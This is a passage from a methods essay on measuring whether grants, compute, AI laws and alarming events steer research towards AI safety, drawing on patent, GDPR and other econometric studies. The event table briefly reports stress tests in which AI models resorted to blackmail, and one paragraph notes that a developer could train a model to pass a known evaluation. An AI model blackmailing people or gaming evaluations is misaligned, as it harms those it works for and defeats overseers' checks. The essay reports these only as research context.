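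Funders could create better shocks themselves by randomising the order in which they fund topics. Borusyak and colleagues describe a study of a public works programme in Addis Ababa that started in randomly chosen neighbourhoods. Economists measured each local labour market's exposure by the share of its workers who commuted from those neighbourhoods. Similarly, a safety funder that plans calls for proposals on 20 topics over two years could draw their order at random. Labs that had already worked on the early topics would then be exposed to the money sooner by chance, and the sample could cover the whole field, including labs that never apply. The 2026 surge was not randomised, but a team that wants to study it should save records of labs' topic mixes up to 2025 now, before the new money changes them.

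### Government money and AI patents

Two studies have tried to measure how government support affects the direction of AI research, though neither deals with safety. *The direction of technical change in AI and the trajectory effects of government funding* (Iori, Martinelli and Mina, 2021) examined 114,670 American AI patents granted between 1976 and 2019. Government bodies owned 929 of them, and 3,597 acknowledged federal money. The study mapped the citations between patents and gave each patent a score that is high when many chains of later inventions run through it. Patents with government support scored 224 per cent higher than others, after adjusting for technical field and stage of development, and the gap was widest among early patents.

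The government may have picked topics that were about to take off anyway. To address this, Iori and colleagues used defence research as an instrument, reasoning that military spending follows geopolitics. For each patent, they counted the defence-related patents in the same technology classes a year earlier. The coefficient on government support rose from 1.2 in the ordinary regression to 45.9. Because the influence score is in logarithms, this would mean government support multiplies a patent's influence by e^45.9, or nearly 10^20.

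An effect of that size is impossible, though Iori and colleagues take the result as broad confirmation. The estimate is probably too large because technology classes with many military patents are influential for reasons other than government support. Fewer than 4 per cent of the patents had government support, so the instrument can change the chance of support only slightly. The estimate is divided by that small change, which magnifies any direct link between defence patents and influence. The instrument easily passed the usual test of strength, but that test only checks whether the instrument predicts government support.

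Comparing each supported patent with a similar unsupported one gave a more believable coefficient of 1.4, though the matching used only technical field and stage of development. When the economists replaced their score with ordinary citation counts, the effect of government support was generally negative. The study is decent evidence that government-backed patents lay on the main lines of AI development, but it can't show how much AI research would have gone in another direction without the money.

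In *Innovation Policies and Inventors’ Productivity*, Liu, Moshirian and colleagues compared AI inventors in 42 countries before and after each country's first national AI policy, using countries without a policy at that point as the comparison group. The share of novel patents rose by 2.8 percentage points, or about 11 per cent of its average. The number of AI patents per inventor fell by about 9 per cent relative to the comparison group, although it kept rising in absolute terms. Average citations per patent fell by 30 per cent. Liu and colleagues conclude that the policies moved inventors towards riskier projects, which take longer and fail more often.

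Several checks support a link with the policies. The groups followed similar trends beforehand, and patents outside AI fell much less, by a statistically insignificant amount. When the economists assigned policy dates to countries at random, only about 3 per cent of the simulations produced a comparable fall.

The evidence that research became more novel is weaker than it looks. A patent counts as novel if nobody filed a very similar AI patent in the same year. If inventors stopped filing near-duplicates of their own inventions, total patents would fall and a larger share of the rest would count as novel, even if the research had not changed. The treatment is also very broad, since for the United States it begins with a robotics programme in 2011 and includes every later American policy as a continuation of it. The design can estimate what tends to follow a country's decision to promote AI,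 but not the effect of an extra million dollars. Governments also tend to make that decision when AI looks promising.

### Computing power as a separate lever

Funders can also give researchers computing power, or compute. The National AI Research Resource pilot in the United States and the AI Research Resource in Britain offer time on large computers, and companies give credits for their cloud services. A study should record compute separately from cash because the two can affect the direction of research differently. A lab can spend cash on an extra researcher, while compute helps only those who have experiments to run.

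General compute may favour capabilities research. Much of that work consists of training models and comparing their scores, so more compute produces more results almost immediately. Some safety projects depend more on skilled people, careful reading of model outputs or access to a company's unreleased models. Suppose a 1 per cent increase in compute raises capabilities output by 0.3 per cent and safety output by 0.1 per cent. Doubling everyone's compute would then raise capabilities output by 23 per cent and safety output by 7 per cent, so the ratio of safety to capabilities output would fall by 13 per cent.

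The same subsidy could instead raise safety researchers' output more than other researchers' if they are the most short of compute. Companies already have large computers, while a university group that wants to study deception in a large model may be unable to run it at all.

Earmarking compute for safety may not increase safety research, because labs can move their own resources. If a lab already spends $100,000 a year on compute for safety experiments and receives $50,000 in safety credits, it can run the same experiments and use the $50,000 it saves to train a more capable model. The funder's records would show $50,000 of safety compute whether or not the lab ran any additional safety experiments.

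The national policy study offers only weak evidence about compute. Another version of it, *Innovation Policy and Inventors' Productivity* (Liu, Moshirian and colleagues), splits the policies into four types. Patenting fell most after "AI enablers and other incentives", a type that includes public computing infrastructure. But that type also covers prizes, data sharing, training and public awareness campaigns, so the fall can't be attributed to computing infrastructure.

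### A test with an oversubscribed computer

When researchers request more time on a public computer than is available, the operator can hold a lottery among suitable applicants, as a grant funder can. In *Scientific Grant Funding*, Azoulay and Li (2022) suggest that science funders use randomised experiments to find out which of their practices work. Computing time is easy to randomise because the operator has to ration it anyway.

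Suppose 300 suitable groups apply and 100 win. Two years later, with papers labelled as in the grant lottery, the averages per group might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Winners | Losers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor hours used, from any source | 40,000 | 15,000 | 25,000 |
| Safety papers | 0.30 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Capabilities papers | 2.4 | 1.8 | 33% |

Here the computer increased safety research, but the ratio of safety to capabilities research fell by 10 per cent, so the field moved towards capabilities. Winning the draw also serves as an instrument for compute. Losers bought or borrowed some time elsewhere, so the team divides the extra papers by the 25,000 more hours that winners used than losers, not by the full 40,000. Each additional 100,000 hours produced 0.2 safety papers and 2.4 capabilities papers.

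The operator could add a third group that wins the same number of computing hours but may use them only for safety projects. If this group publishes no more safety papers than the winners of unrestricted time, the restriction probably failed because labs moved their own compute to other work.

The sample must include enough safety researchers to measure an effect among them. If only 30 of the 300 applicants have worked on safety before, about 10 of them win and 20 lose. For a yes/no outcome such as publishing any safety paper, with a 50 per cent baseline, the team could then reliably detect only a difference of at least 54 percentage points. With 150 safety applicants, 50 of them winners, that minimum falls to 24 points. A single round on one machine may not attract 150 safety applicants, so several computing centres might need to pool their results.

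Some operators will refuse to hold a lottery, but their queue records may offer a substitute. Jobs on a shared computer wait while other people are using it, so two groups with equal allocations can get their results weeks apart for reasons neither controls. The team could compare groups whose jobs waited unexpectedly long with groups whose jobs did not. It would have to compare jobs submitted in the same week, because queues are longest just before conference deadlines, when the most productive groups also submit the most work.

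## Comparing labs more and less exposed to AI regulation

Regulation can also steer research. A company that must test its models for dangerous abilities before release has a reason to invent better tests. If the rule affects some labs more than others, researchers can compare those labs to estimate its effect. Nobody seems to have done this with an AI safety law yet. The closest studies concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how organisations may use the personal data of people in the European Union. It became law in 2016 and enforceable in May 2018.

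### Estimating the effect year by year

Few rules divide labs neatly into regulated and unregulated, so the team gives each lab i an exposure E(i) between 0 and 1, measured before the rule. It then estimates:

PAPERS(i,t) = η(i) · exp[ T(t) + Σ β(k) · E(i) · 1(t = k) ] + u(i,t)

PAPERS is the number of safety papers, η(i) is the lab's fixed effect, T(t) is the year effect and u(i,t) is the error. The term 1(t = k) equals 1 in year k and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers every year except a base year. Each β(k) measures how much the gap in safety papers between more and less exposed labs changed between the base year and year k. If β(k) is 0.5 two years after the rule, the number of safety papers relative to the base year is about 35 per cent higher at a lab with an exposure of 0.8 than at a lab with an exposure of 0.2, since e^(0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 1.35.

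The coefficients from before the rule help the team interpret the later ones. In these invented examples, the rule starts in year 0 and the base year is −1:

| Year | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule raises safety work | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Exposed labs were already growing faster | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Labs prepared a year early | −0.20 | −0.21 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

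The first two rows end at the same value, but in the second the rule had no effect, because the gap kept widening at the same pace as before. Flat coefficients before the rule support the parallel-trends assumption but don't prove it. In a small panel, the coefficients may be too imprecise to reveal a trend as large as the supposed effect.

In the third row, labs anticipated the rule and began to respond when the government announced it, so a base year of −1 hides two thirds of the effect. The team should use a base year before the announcement, which for the GDPR means 2015 rather than 2017.

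Comparing labs with different degrees of exposure is also difficult because the response may not increase steadily with exposure. Suppose a rule adds no safety papers at labs with zero exposure, six at labs with an exposure of 0.5, and four at fully exposed labs, which were already doing most of what it requires. Researchers who compared only the last two groups would conclude that regulation reduces safety research, although it increased safety research at both. They can't detect this mistake from the data if they have no unexposed labs.

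### Rules that start at different times

Comparisons can also go wrong when different labs come under regulation in different years. Suppose two groups of labs would each publish ten safety papers a year without regulation, and that a rule adds two papers in its first year and six in its second:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs regulated from 2026 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Labs regulated from 2027 | 10 | 10 | 12 |

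A standard regression with lab effects, year effects and one variable for whether a lab is regulated estimates an effect of exactly zero. The 2026 comparison correctly shows that the first group gained two papers relative to the second. In 2027, the regression uses the first group as the comparison for the second, but the first group's output is still rising because of its own rule. The second group gains two papers and the first gains four, so the difference of −2 cancels the +2 from 2026.

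Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing newly regulated labs only with labs that are not yet regulated. In this example, that gives the correct estimate of two papers for the first year, but no estimate for 2027, when every lab is regulated. The problem arises in any study like Koski's *Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments* (2025), which uses the staggered introduction of data protection laws to study research spending at large drug and biotechnology firms from 2013 to 2023.

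### The GDPR and the direction of AI patents

In *Data-Biased Innovation*, Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024) examined whether inventors turn to kinds of AI that need less data when a law makes personal data harder to use. This question is much like the one about safety research. They used patent applications from 57 countries and 76 industries between 2010 and 2021.

The researchers first sorted AI technologies by how much data each needs. *Innovation and the GDPR*, a review of the evidence by Martin and von Grafenstein (2026), reports that deep learning was classed as data-intensive. The data-saving group contains systems based on hand-written rules, Bayesian methods (which combine data with prior assumptions), transfer learning (which reuses what a model learned on another task) and synthetic data. The border is debatable, since many developers apply transfer learning to deep networks.

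Frey and colleagues then compared applicants with more and less exposure to EU markets before and after the GDPR. Two of the three economists had already worked out such a measure for a study of company profits. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, defined it as:

GDPR(c,j,t) = S(c,j) · 1(t ≥ 2018)

S(c,j) is the share of consumer sales by industry j in country c that went to EU consumers in 2010. The measure leaves out sales to other businesses, which are less likely to involve personal data. Every firm in the same industry and country gets the same value, so an American software company with no European customers looks as exposed as one that earns half its revenue in Europe.

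In that study, which left out EU companies, more exposed technology firms lost 2.1 per cent of their profits, but their sales did not fall. The economists found no such effect when they assumed the law had passed in other years or when they looked at mining companies. They did not call the link causal, because exposure might be related to something they had not measured.

In the patent study, more exposed applicants filed more data-saving patents and fewer data-intensive ones after the GDPR. The size of this shift is less clear because two sources report it in different units. *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?*, an article about the study, quotes it as finding that EU-based applicants increased data-saving patents by 1.6 percentage points and reduced data-intensive ones by 1.5 points. Martin and von Grafenstein report the same numbers as percentage changes. If 20 per cent of an applicant's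 AI patents had been data-saving, a rise of 1.6 percentage points in that share would be an 8 per cent increase, not a 1.6 per cent one. The article also quotes a change of about 1 per cent "in absolute terms" for all exposed applicants, which suggests that percentage points are the right unit. A benchmark for an AI safety study should use the unit in the original regression tables.

The shift came mainly from EU-based firms, which makes it harder to attribute to the GDPR. The law also covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU, and its largest fines depend on worldwide turnover, so foreign firms with many European customers should have responded too. Perhaps the law matters more to firms whose data are mostly European. But anything else that changed for European firms around 2018 could produce the same pattern. American investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 while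 European investment stagnated, according to Martin and von Grafenstein. European firms with less money for computing power might have done less deep learning even without the GDPR.

### Why studies of the same law disagree

*Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025) compared whole countries and found that those under the GDPR produced fewer AI patents than others after the law was announced. The data cover more than 550,000 patents, according to Northeastern Global News. A count of all AI patents can't show whether the remaining research changed direction, and a country-level comparison can't separate exposed from unexposed firms within a country.

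Two student theses provide little evidence that the GDPR changed AI innovation. In *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation*, a bachelor's thesis, Rydfors (2025) compared Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with Canada and Israel and found no statistically significant change in AI patenting or shift towards data-saving fields. With five countries, that result is compatible with either no effect or a shift as modest as the one Frey and colleagues report. In *The effect of the GDPR on AI innovation*, a master's thesis, Desmet (2025) studied patents, publications and venture capital from 2014 to 2020. Most of the estimated effects were negative but not significant.

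*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) measured firms' data storage and computing, which are closer to what the GDPR regulates. It used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare EU firms with similar American firms, leaving out multinationals so that no firm was partly under both systems. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26 per cent less data and used 15 per cent less computing than the American firms, relative to earlier trends. These figures imply about 13 per cent less data per unit of computing (0.74 / 0.85 ≈ 0.87).

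These declines are relative to American firms. Martin and von Grafenstein point out that European demand for cloud services roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2022, but American use apparently grew faster. They suspect that the American AI boom explains much of the gap. They also note that manufacturers showed the largest drop, 40 per cent for storage, although software and service firms presumably handle more personal data. Demirer and colleagues got similar results when they looked only at start-ups or excluded firms with several cloud providers. Those checks address whether firms moved their data elsewhere, but not whether the American AI boom caused the gap.

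| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and colleagues | Applicants with more and less EU exposure | Type of AI patent | Shift towards data-saving patents |
| Yoon and colleagues | Countries with and without the GDPR | Number of AI patents | Fall |
| Rydfors | Three EU countries with Canada and Israel | Number and type of AI patents | No significant change |
| Demirer and colleagues | Domestic EU and American firms | Cloud storage and computing | Relative falls of 26 and 15 per cent |

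Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different outcomes. A law can at the same time reduce the total amount of AI research, move the rest towards data-saving methods and cut data storage by a quarter. Martin and von Grafenstein report that EU firms' total AI patenting fell by 1.1 per cent, in addition to the shift in the patent study. They also describe German survey research in which total innovation held steady up to 2020 but its composition changed. Sales from products new only to the firm rose by 1.8 per cent, while sales from products new to the market fell by 0.9 per cent.

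The estimate also depends on which date the study treats as the law's start. If the law lowered patenting by 10 per cent from 2018 to 2021 but not before, a study that counts 2016 and 2017 as treated years would find an average fall of about 7 per cent. An AI study should report results for both possible start dates, announcement and enforcement.

### Whether mandates redirect research more than prices do

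AI laws mostly tell developers what to do instead of taxing risky behaviour. Car research offers a way to compare the two approaches, because governments have used both fuel taxes and emission standards. Rozendaal and Vollebergh, in the 2021 version of their study, defined the stringency of a standard as:

stringency = average emissions now − most recently announced target

They set stringency to zero if the target is voluntary or the average carmaker already meets it. In 1998 and 1999, carmakers agreed with the EU on a voluntary target of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, which only two firms achieved. In 2009 the EU announced a mandatory target of 130 grams for 2015, about 15 per cent below the 2008 average. On this measure, stringency rose from zero to roughly 23 grams in 2009, six years before the target year. Earlier studies had used the level of the standard and failed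 to find a robust effect.

With the new measure, standards increased clean patents. Fuel taxes also did, though less clearly, but pre-tax fuel prices did not. Rozendaal and Vollebergh found no evidence that standards or taxes reduced dirty patents. Similarly, a mandate for AI labs might increase safety research without slowing capabilities research.

The study is good evidence that a binding mandate can redirect research, but weaker evidence that mandates work better than prices. Fuel taxes were fairly stable between 2000 and 2016, while European and American standards tightened sharply, so the data contain more information about standards. The study also measures changes in standards in grams and changes in taxes in percentages, so the two effects can't be compared directly. Rozendaal and Vollebergh say that ranking them would require a detailed model of how firms choose among options.

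A mandate sometimes produces no research because companies can comply in other ways. A carmaker can meet an emissions standard by selling more small cars or reducing horsepower. Fiat Chrysler paid Tesla to have the two companies' fleets counted together, and some manufacturers tuned cars to emit less in laboratory tests than on the road. An AI developer could likewise run existing tests, write more documents, train its model to pass a known evaluation or keep the model out of the regulated market. It has a reason to pay for new safety research only if these responses are too costly or don't satisfy the regulator. Many AI rules require companies to "assess" or "mitigate" risks without setting a numerical target, which makes it hard to measure how far a company is from complying.

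### The AI laws and their dates

Three laws are the obvious candidates for a study. The dates below come from the EU's law as adopted in 2024 and the American laws as signed, updated for New York's later amendments.

| Law | Developers covered | Start of duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of such models in the EU, with extra safety duties for the most capable (presumed above 10^25 training operations) | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026; models already on the market have until August 2027 |
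| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most capable models | January 2027 |

The EU's extra duties include testing models, reducing serious risks and reporting incidents. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, and the RAISE Act has similar aims.

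These dates are close together and the laws cover many of the same companies, so it will be hard to separate their effects. By December 2026 there were only 16 months of data after the EU duties began and 11 after SB 53 took effect. Governments can also change the rules during the study. MacCarthy and Propp (2025) describe a proposed EU package that would amend both the AI Act and the GDPR. Because labs plan for the rules they expect, the team should record what each law required and what lawmakers had proposed at every date in the panel.

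The GDPR studies used patents as the outcome, but this comparison can't because some AI labs have too few. IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* counts only seven patent applications by Anthropic in 2025 and no AI patents held by DeepSeek or xAI. The team needs labelled papers, staff records or both.

### Building an exposure measure

For the EU rules, a simple measure multiplies three quantities, all fixed before 2024:

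E(i) = C(i) · M(i) · G(i)

C(i) is 1 if the lab had trained a model above the compute threshold and 0 otherwise. M(i) is the share of its revenue from the EU. G(i) is the share of the required practices that it did not yet follow, which plays the same part as the distance to the target for cars. Four invented labs show how the measure works:

| | Above the threshold (C) | EU revenue (M) | Practices missing (G) | Exposure (E) |
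|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 1 | 30% | 20% | 0.06 |
| Lab B | 1 | 30% | 80% | 0.24 |
| Lab C | 1 | 5% | 80% | 0.04 |
| Lab D | 0 | 60% | 90% | 0 |

Labs A and B sell equally in Europe, but B has four times as much to change. Each part of the measure has a weakness. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so C is often based on outside estimates, and a lab may later keep a model just below the threshold to avoid the duties. EU revenue may understate the pressure on a lab if fines depend on worldwide turnover, but a lab with few European customers can also withhold a product there. G partly measures how much a lab already cared about safety, and labs that cared more may have changed differently even without the regulation. The team should therefore report results with and without G.

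Firm-level records, where they exist, are better than industry averages. A study of drug companies, whose abstract is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *GDPR is worse than you had thought* (2025), measured exposure by how much each firm relied on EU trial sites before the GDPR. More exposed firms later started fewer clinical trials. For AI, a comparable record might be where each lab had customers and offices in 2023.

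### When every leading lab is exposed

The year effects absorb any response that all labs share. If the AI Act led every leading developer to do 30 per cent more safety research, a comparison among them would show no effect. The design can detect only differences in response between labs, which may be small. Suppose exposure at the leading labs ranges from 0.2 to 0.4 and the true coefficient is 0.5. The most exposed lab would gain about 10 per cent relative to the least exposed, or four papers at a lab that publishes 40 a year. Chance alone can easily move such a count by six. The small number of labs also makes inference harder.

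Comparing topics within each lab may help, because the EU rules and SB 53 create a direct need for tests of dangerous capabilities but less need for interpretability. If a lab's papers on such tests rise from 10 to 16 while its other safety papers rise from 20 to 26, the regulated topic has grown by 23 per cent relative to the rest (1.6 / 1.3). Anything that raises all of the lab's safety work by the same proportion leaves this ratio unchanged. The ratio overstates the gain if the lab moved people from interpretability to testing, so the team should also report both counts.

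Universities could serve as the less exposed comparison group, because the AI Act exempts models and systems developed and put into service only for scientific research. However, Wernick and Meding (2026) argue in *Position* that the exemption is narrower than many researchers think. In their reading, it covers use inside a research project but may not cover posting a model online for others to download, even for free, which leading conferences encourage. The Act can also apply to researchers outside the EU if their system is available there. Their argument interprets ambiguous wording, and the European Commission describes AI research before a product reaches the market as outside the Act.

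What researchers believe about the law may matter as much to the study as what a court would decide. If a quarter of university groups respond to the Act just as companies do, comparing companies with universities will show only three quarters of the true effect. The team could also make use of the ambiguity by testing whether groups that regularly released models before 2024 changed their research more after the Act than groups that published only papers.

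### Voluntary promises and compliance reports

AI companies made voluntary commitments before the laws took effect. Seven companies made commitments to the White House in July 2023 that included testing their models before release, and 16 made broader safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. If labs kept these promises, G was already low when the legal duties began, and the law's measured effect will be small.

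Regulation may have been unnecessary, or companies may have acted because they expected it. Comparing signatories with other labs won't show which explanation is right, because companies chose whether to sign. Starting the panel before July 2023 at least keeps the early response in the data. The team can also date each commitment separately and check whether safety work rose when labs signed, when legislators agreed on a law, or when the legal duties began.

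Once a law applies, companies produce compliance documents that resemble research. If a lab publishes 12 safety papers a year before SB 53, and 12 papers plus six compliance reports a year afterwards, counting the reports as papers gives a false 50 per cent rise. The GDPR had a similar effect on innovation figures. Frey and Presidente found faster patenting in technologies related to compliance, and Martin and von Grafenstein suggest that some of what was counted as innovation in Germany was firms altering existing products to satisfy the law.

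Some compliance work is real research, such as a new method for testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Labellers could count a report as safety research only if it contains a new method or an experiment that others can learn from, and record other reports separately. They should apply the same rule to reports from before the law, because many labs were already publishing safety documents with their models then.

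## Measuring the response to events that draw attention to AI risk

Open letters, accidents and alarming test results, like grants and laws, might move researchers towards safety. They can change what researchers worry about, what students choose to study and what customers ask for. News of such an event reaches every lab on the same day, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Evaluators have to estimate what would have happened without the event, using earlier data, other fields, or differences in how closely people were already following the subject.

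### Candidate events

| Date | Event | Other changes around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | New tools, money and people in AI; the collapse of FTX |
| 22 March 2023 | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier |
| 30 May 2023 | Researchers and company leaders sign a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war | The pause letter was two months old |
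| 20 June 2025 | Anthropic publishes stress tests in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail | The Alignment Project opened its first round in July |
| 13 April 2026 | An AI model completes a 32-step simulated network attack for the first time, in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute | Philanthropic funding was tripling, and preprints of all kinds were surging |

ChatGPT's release is the best-known of these dates but a poor one for measuring the effect of concern about risk. It gave researchers a tool for writing and coding, gave safety researchers a new system to test, and brought investors and newcomers into AI. A rise in safety papers after November 2022 could have come from any of these changes. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) cites evidence that the launch raised returns on AI-related financial assets. *ChatGPT* (2023), a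 review of the first two and a half months after the release, found 48 arXiv papers about the chatbot, mostly on education and practical applications rather than danger.

Some economists have isolated the effect of ChatGPT by comparing places with and without access to it, such as Italy during its temporary ban with France and Austria. A safety study could use the places without access to help separate the effect of concern about AI risk from the effect of using the tool. Researchers there read much the same news but used ChatGPT less, so a rise in their safety work would be more likely to reflect concern. The comparison would be imperfect because people can get around a block and money can cross borders.

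The pause letter and the extinction statement are better events for measuring how researchers respond to attention to AI risk, since neither gave anyone a new tool or a grant. But GPT-4 came out shortly before the letter and may have alarmed researchers on its own.

### Forecasts, comparison fields and prior attention

The simplest method is to fit a trend to the months before the event and extend it:

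ln N(t) = α + β · t + month effect + error

N(t) is the number of papers in month t, and the month effect accounts for seasonal patterns such as conference deadlines. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual count and the forecast, assuming the old trend would have continued.

This assumption becomes risky over long periods. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) examined a surge in mathematics papers on arXiv, which listed 47,127 from January to August 2026. That was 36.8 per cent more than a trend fitted from January 2018 to November 2022 would predict. Starting the trend in 2020 instead raised the excess to 62.1 per cent, because a small difference in slope compounds over almost four years.

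A comparison field replaces the old trend with what happened elsewhere. If no single field is similar enough, the team can build a synthetic control, a weighted mix of fields that tracked the one under study before the event. It chooses the weights w(j) to minimise this sum over the earlier months:

Σ [ Y(t) − Σ w(j) · Y(j,t) ]²

Y(t) is the log count in the field under study and Y(j,t) is the log count in comparison field j. The weights must be non-negative and sum to one. Nee and colleagues also penalised large weights so that the result would not depend on one or two fields.

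Their mix of 18 other arXiv fields predicted 42,113 mathematics papers, so the actual number was 11.9 per cent higher. About 60 per cent of the excess over the old trend was therefore growth that other fields shared. AI tools probably raised output in those fields too, and the method removes that shared rise. Likewise, if a synthetic control for safety research were built from other machine-learning topics, it would remove any effect ChatGPT had on machine learning as a whole. It would show whether research changed direction, but not how much extra safety work the event caused.

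The third method compares researchers who had paid different amounts of attention to AI risk before the event. The team could score each researcher by how often their earlier papers cited safety work, then estimate the effect of that exposure in each period, as in a study of regulation. This assumes that researchers with different scores would have followed parallel trends without the event, which is doubtful if those who cite safety research were already moving towards it. The event may also have had the most effect on people who had never heard of AI risk, in which case the less attentive group would respond more and the estimated effect would be negative.

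### An example with monthly counts

Suppose an open letter appears on 31 March, when researchers are posting 100 safety preprints a month and the number has been growing by 4 per cent a month. These are invented counts for the next six months:

| | April | May | June | July | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual safety preprints | 105 | 112 | 124 | 140 | 152 | 158 |
| Forecast from the old trend | 104 | 108 | 112 | 117 | 122 | 127 |
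| Synthetic control | 104 | 109 | 116 | 124 | 131 | 137 |

From July to September there were 450 safety preprints, 23 per cent more than the forecast of 366. If the team had estimated earlier growth at 5 per cent a month instead of 4, the excess over the forecast would have been 17 per cent. The synthetic control predicts 392, which makes the excess 15 per cent.

The team also splits authors by their prior attention to safety. Those who had previously cited safety work posted 192 safety preprints from January to March and 318 from July to September, an increase of 66 per cent. The other authors went from 96 to 132, an increase of 38 per cent. If the first group's output had grown at the same rate as the second's, it would have reached 264 preprints, so the letter appears to have added 54. That is about 14 per cent of the 396 expected from both groups without the letter. The synthetic control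 gives a similar estimate, which is some reassurance because the two methods rely on different assumptions.

### Delays and overlapping windows

In the example, very little happens in the first two months because research takes time. The response to COVID-19 was fast, and papers in the collection that *COVIDScholar* (2020) describes reached their maximum monthly rate by April or May 2020. But quick kinds of study come first. *Outbreaks of publications about emerging infectious diseases* found that case reports on Zika and COVID-19 appeared before studies that follow patients over time, and that clinical trials came last. After an alarming AI event, commentaries may appear within weeks, experiments after several months and conference papers up to a year later, so an early count would mostly measure commentary.

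*Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing* (2025) compared abstracts from before and after ChatGPT's release, leaving out December 2022 to give people time to adopt it. A one-month gap is too short for studying research that takes half a year.

Long delays also make neighbouring events hard to separate. If most of the resulting preprints appear in the third to eighth months after an event, the windows are:

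- ChatGPT: February to July 2023
- Pause letter: June to November 2023
- Extinction statement: August 2023 to January 2024

The six-month window for the letter overlaps the window for the statement by four months. Unless the team knows very precisely how long papers take to appear after an event, it can't tell from monthly totals which of the two prompted a paper posted in September. It is more honest to treat the letter and the statement as one episode and estimate their combined effect.

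### Why the rise in governance grants is not an event study

Recorded grants for AI governance, meaning work on rules and institutions for AI, rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. It is tempting to credit ChatGPT with this 46-fold increase, but the years in between tell against it:

| Year | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance grants ($ million) | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 10.3 | 18.4 |

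ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, when more than half of the rise had already happened. From 2018 to 2022 the grants grew by an average of 125 per cent a year. Extending that trend gives about $23 million for 2023, which would imply that ChatGPT reduced governance grants by a fifth. That conclusion is no more reliable than the first one, because the series has only a handful of yearly figures and no comparison field, and one large grant can dominate a year. In 2019 a single funder committed $55 million over five years to found a policy centre at Georgetown University, three times the 2023 total. The figures also depend on how thoroughly their compilers searched for grants in each year.

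Yearly counts of safety papers don't isolate the effect of a particular event either. Keyword searches on arXiv found 427 in 2022, 890 in 2023 and 2,191 in 2024. This growth could be a delayed response to any of the events of 2022 and 2023, or unrelated to them.

### A radiation scandal and safer scanners

The closest precedent is a study of medical equipment. In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT scans. The *New York Times* published more than 20 articles on medical radiation over two years. In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, Galasso and Luo (2019) tested whether the alarm led companies to invent safer machines. They compared patenting from 2005 to 2015 in eight categories for reducing radiation risk, such as shielding and exposure control, with patenting in 132 other categories for the same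 type of equipment.

After the scandal, each safety category gained 1.78 patents a year relative to the other categories. About 1.63 a year would have been expected without the scandal, so safety patenting rose by about 110 per cent. The gap between safety and other categories had been stable beforehand, then widened over several years. It became statistically significant only in 2013, so a study that stopped after two years would probably have reported no effect.

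The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. Companies may have moved engineers from other scanner features to safety, which would lower patenting in the comparison group and exaggerate the increase. When Galasso and Luo compared the safety patents with patents for MRI, ultrasound or medical implants instead, the increase was between 56 and 87 per cent. It fell to 36 per cent when they also removed every company that patented both implants and scanner technology. A closely related comparison group shares more background changes, but the event is also more likely to affect it.

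The scandal seems to have had its effect mainly through customers. In surveys, the share of patients who believed that CT scans raise the risk of cancer rose from 3 per cent in 2002 to 25 per cent in 2010, and hospitals began replacing their scanners sooner. Regulators also took longer to approve new devices, so the estimate includes some effect of official scrutiny. An open letter about AI may have a smaller effect if customers keep buying the same products.

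Alarm about a technology can also reduce research on it. *What drives innovation in nuclear reactors technologies* (Berthélemy, 2012) found that power plant cancellations after the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl accidents reduced nuclear innovation. A team studying AI research should therefore also estimate the effect on capabilities papers.

### Epidemics, fallout and how long a response lasts

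In *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientific Research*, Riccaboni and Verginer (2021) compared medical topics that were more related to COVID-19 with those that were less related, using 18,926 topics in all. The two groups grew at the same rate in 2019. In 2020, output on the more related topics, weighted by journal standing, was 85 per cent higher than if it had grown like the rest.

Two of their choices weaken this result. They counted a topic as related if enough of its papers also carried a COVID-19 label, so a topic could enter the treated group because many researchers had moved into it. They also set the dividing line where the two groups matched best before 2020, so the groups' similar growth before then is less reassuring. A team studying AI research would make the first mistake if it classed researchers as attentive to risk because they later cited the pause letter.

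In March 2020, the US government passed two bills that each included over $1 billion for coronavirus research, so the response to the pandemic can't be attributed to attention alone.

Estimates of how much the new work displaced other research depend on the outcome measured. Riccaboni and Verginer's estimates imply that publications on unrelated topics that acknowledged grants fell by about 28 per cent between 2019 and 2020. The economists Agarwal and Gaule counted clinical trials by start date and found that trials for other diseases fell by less than 2 per cent while the total rose by nearly 40 per cent. New trials are a better guide to what researchers chose to do in 2020, because many of that year's papers reported older work.

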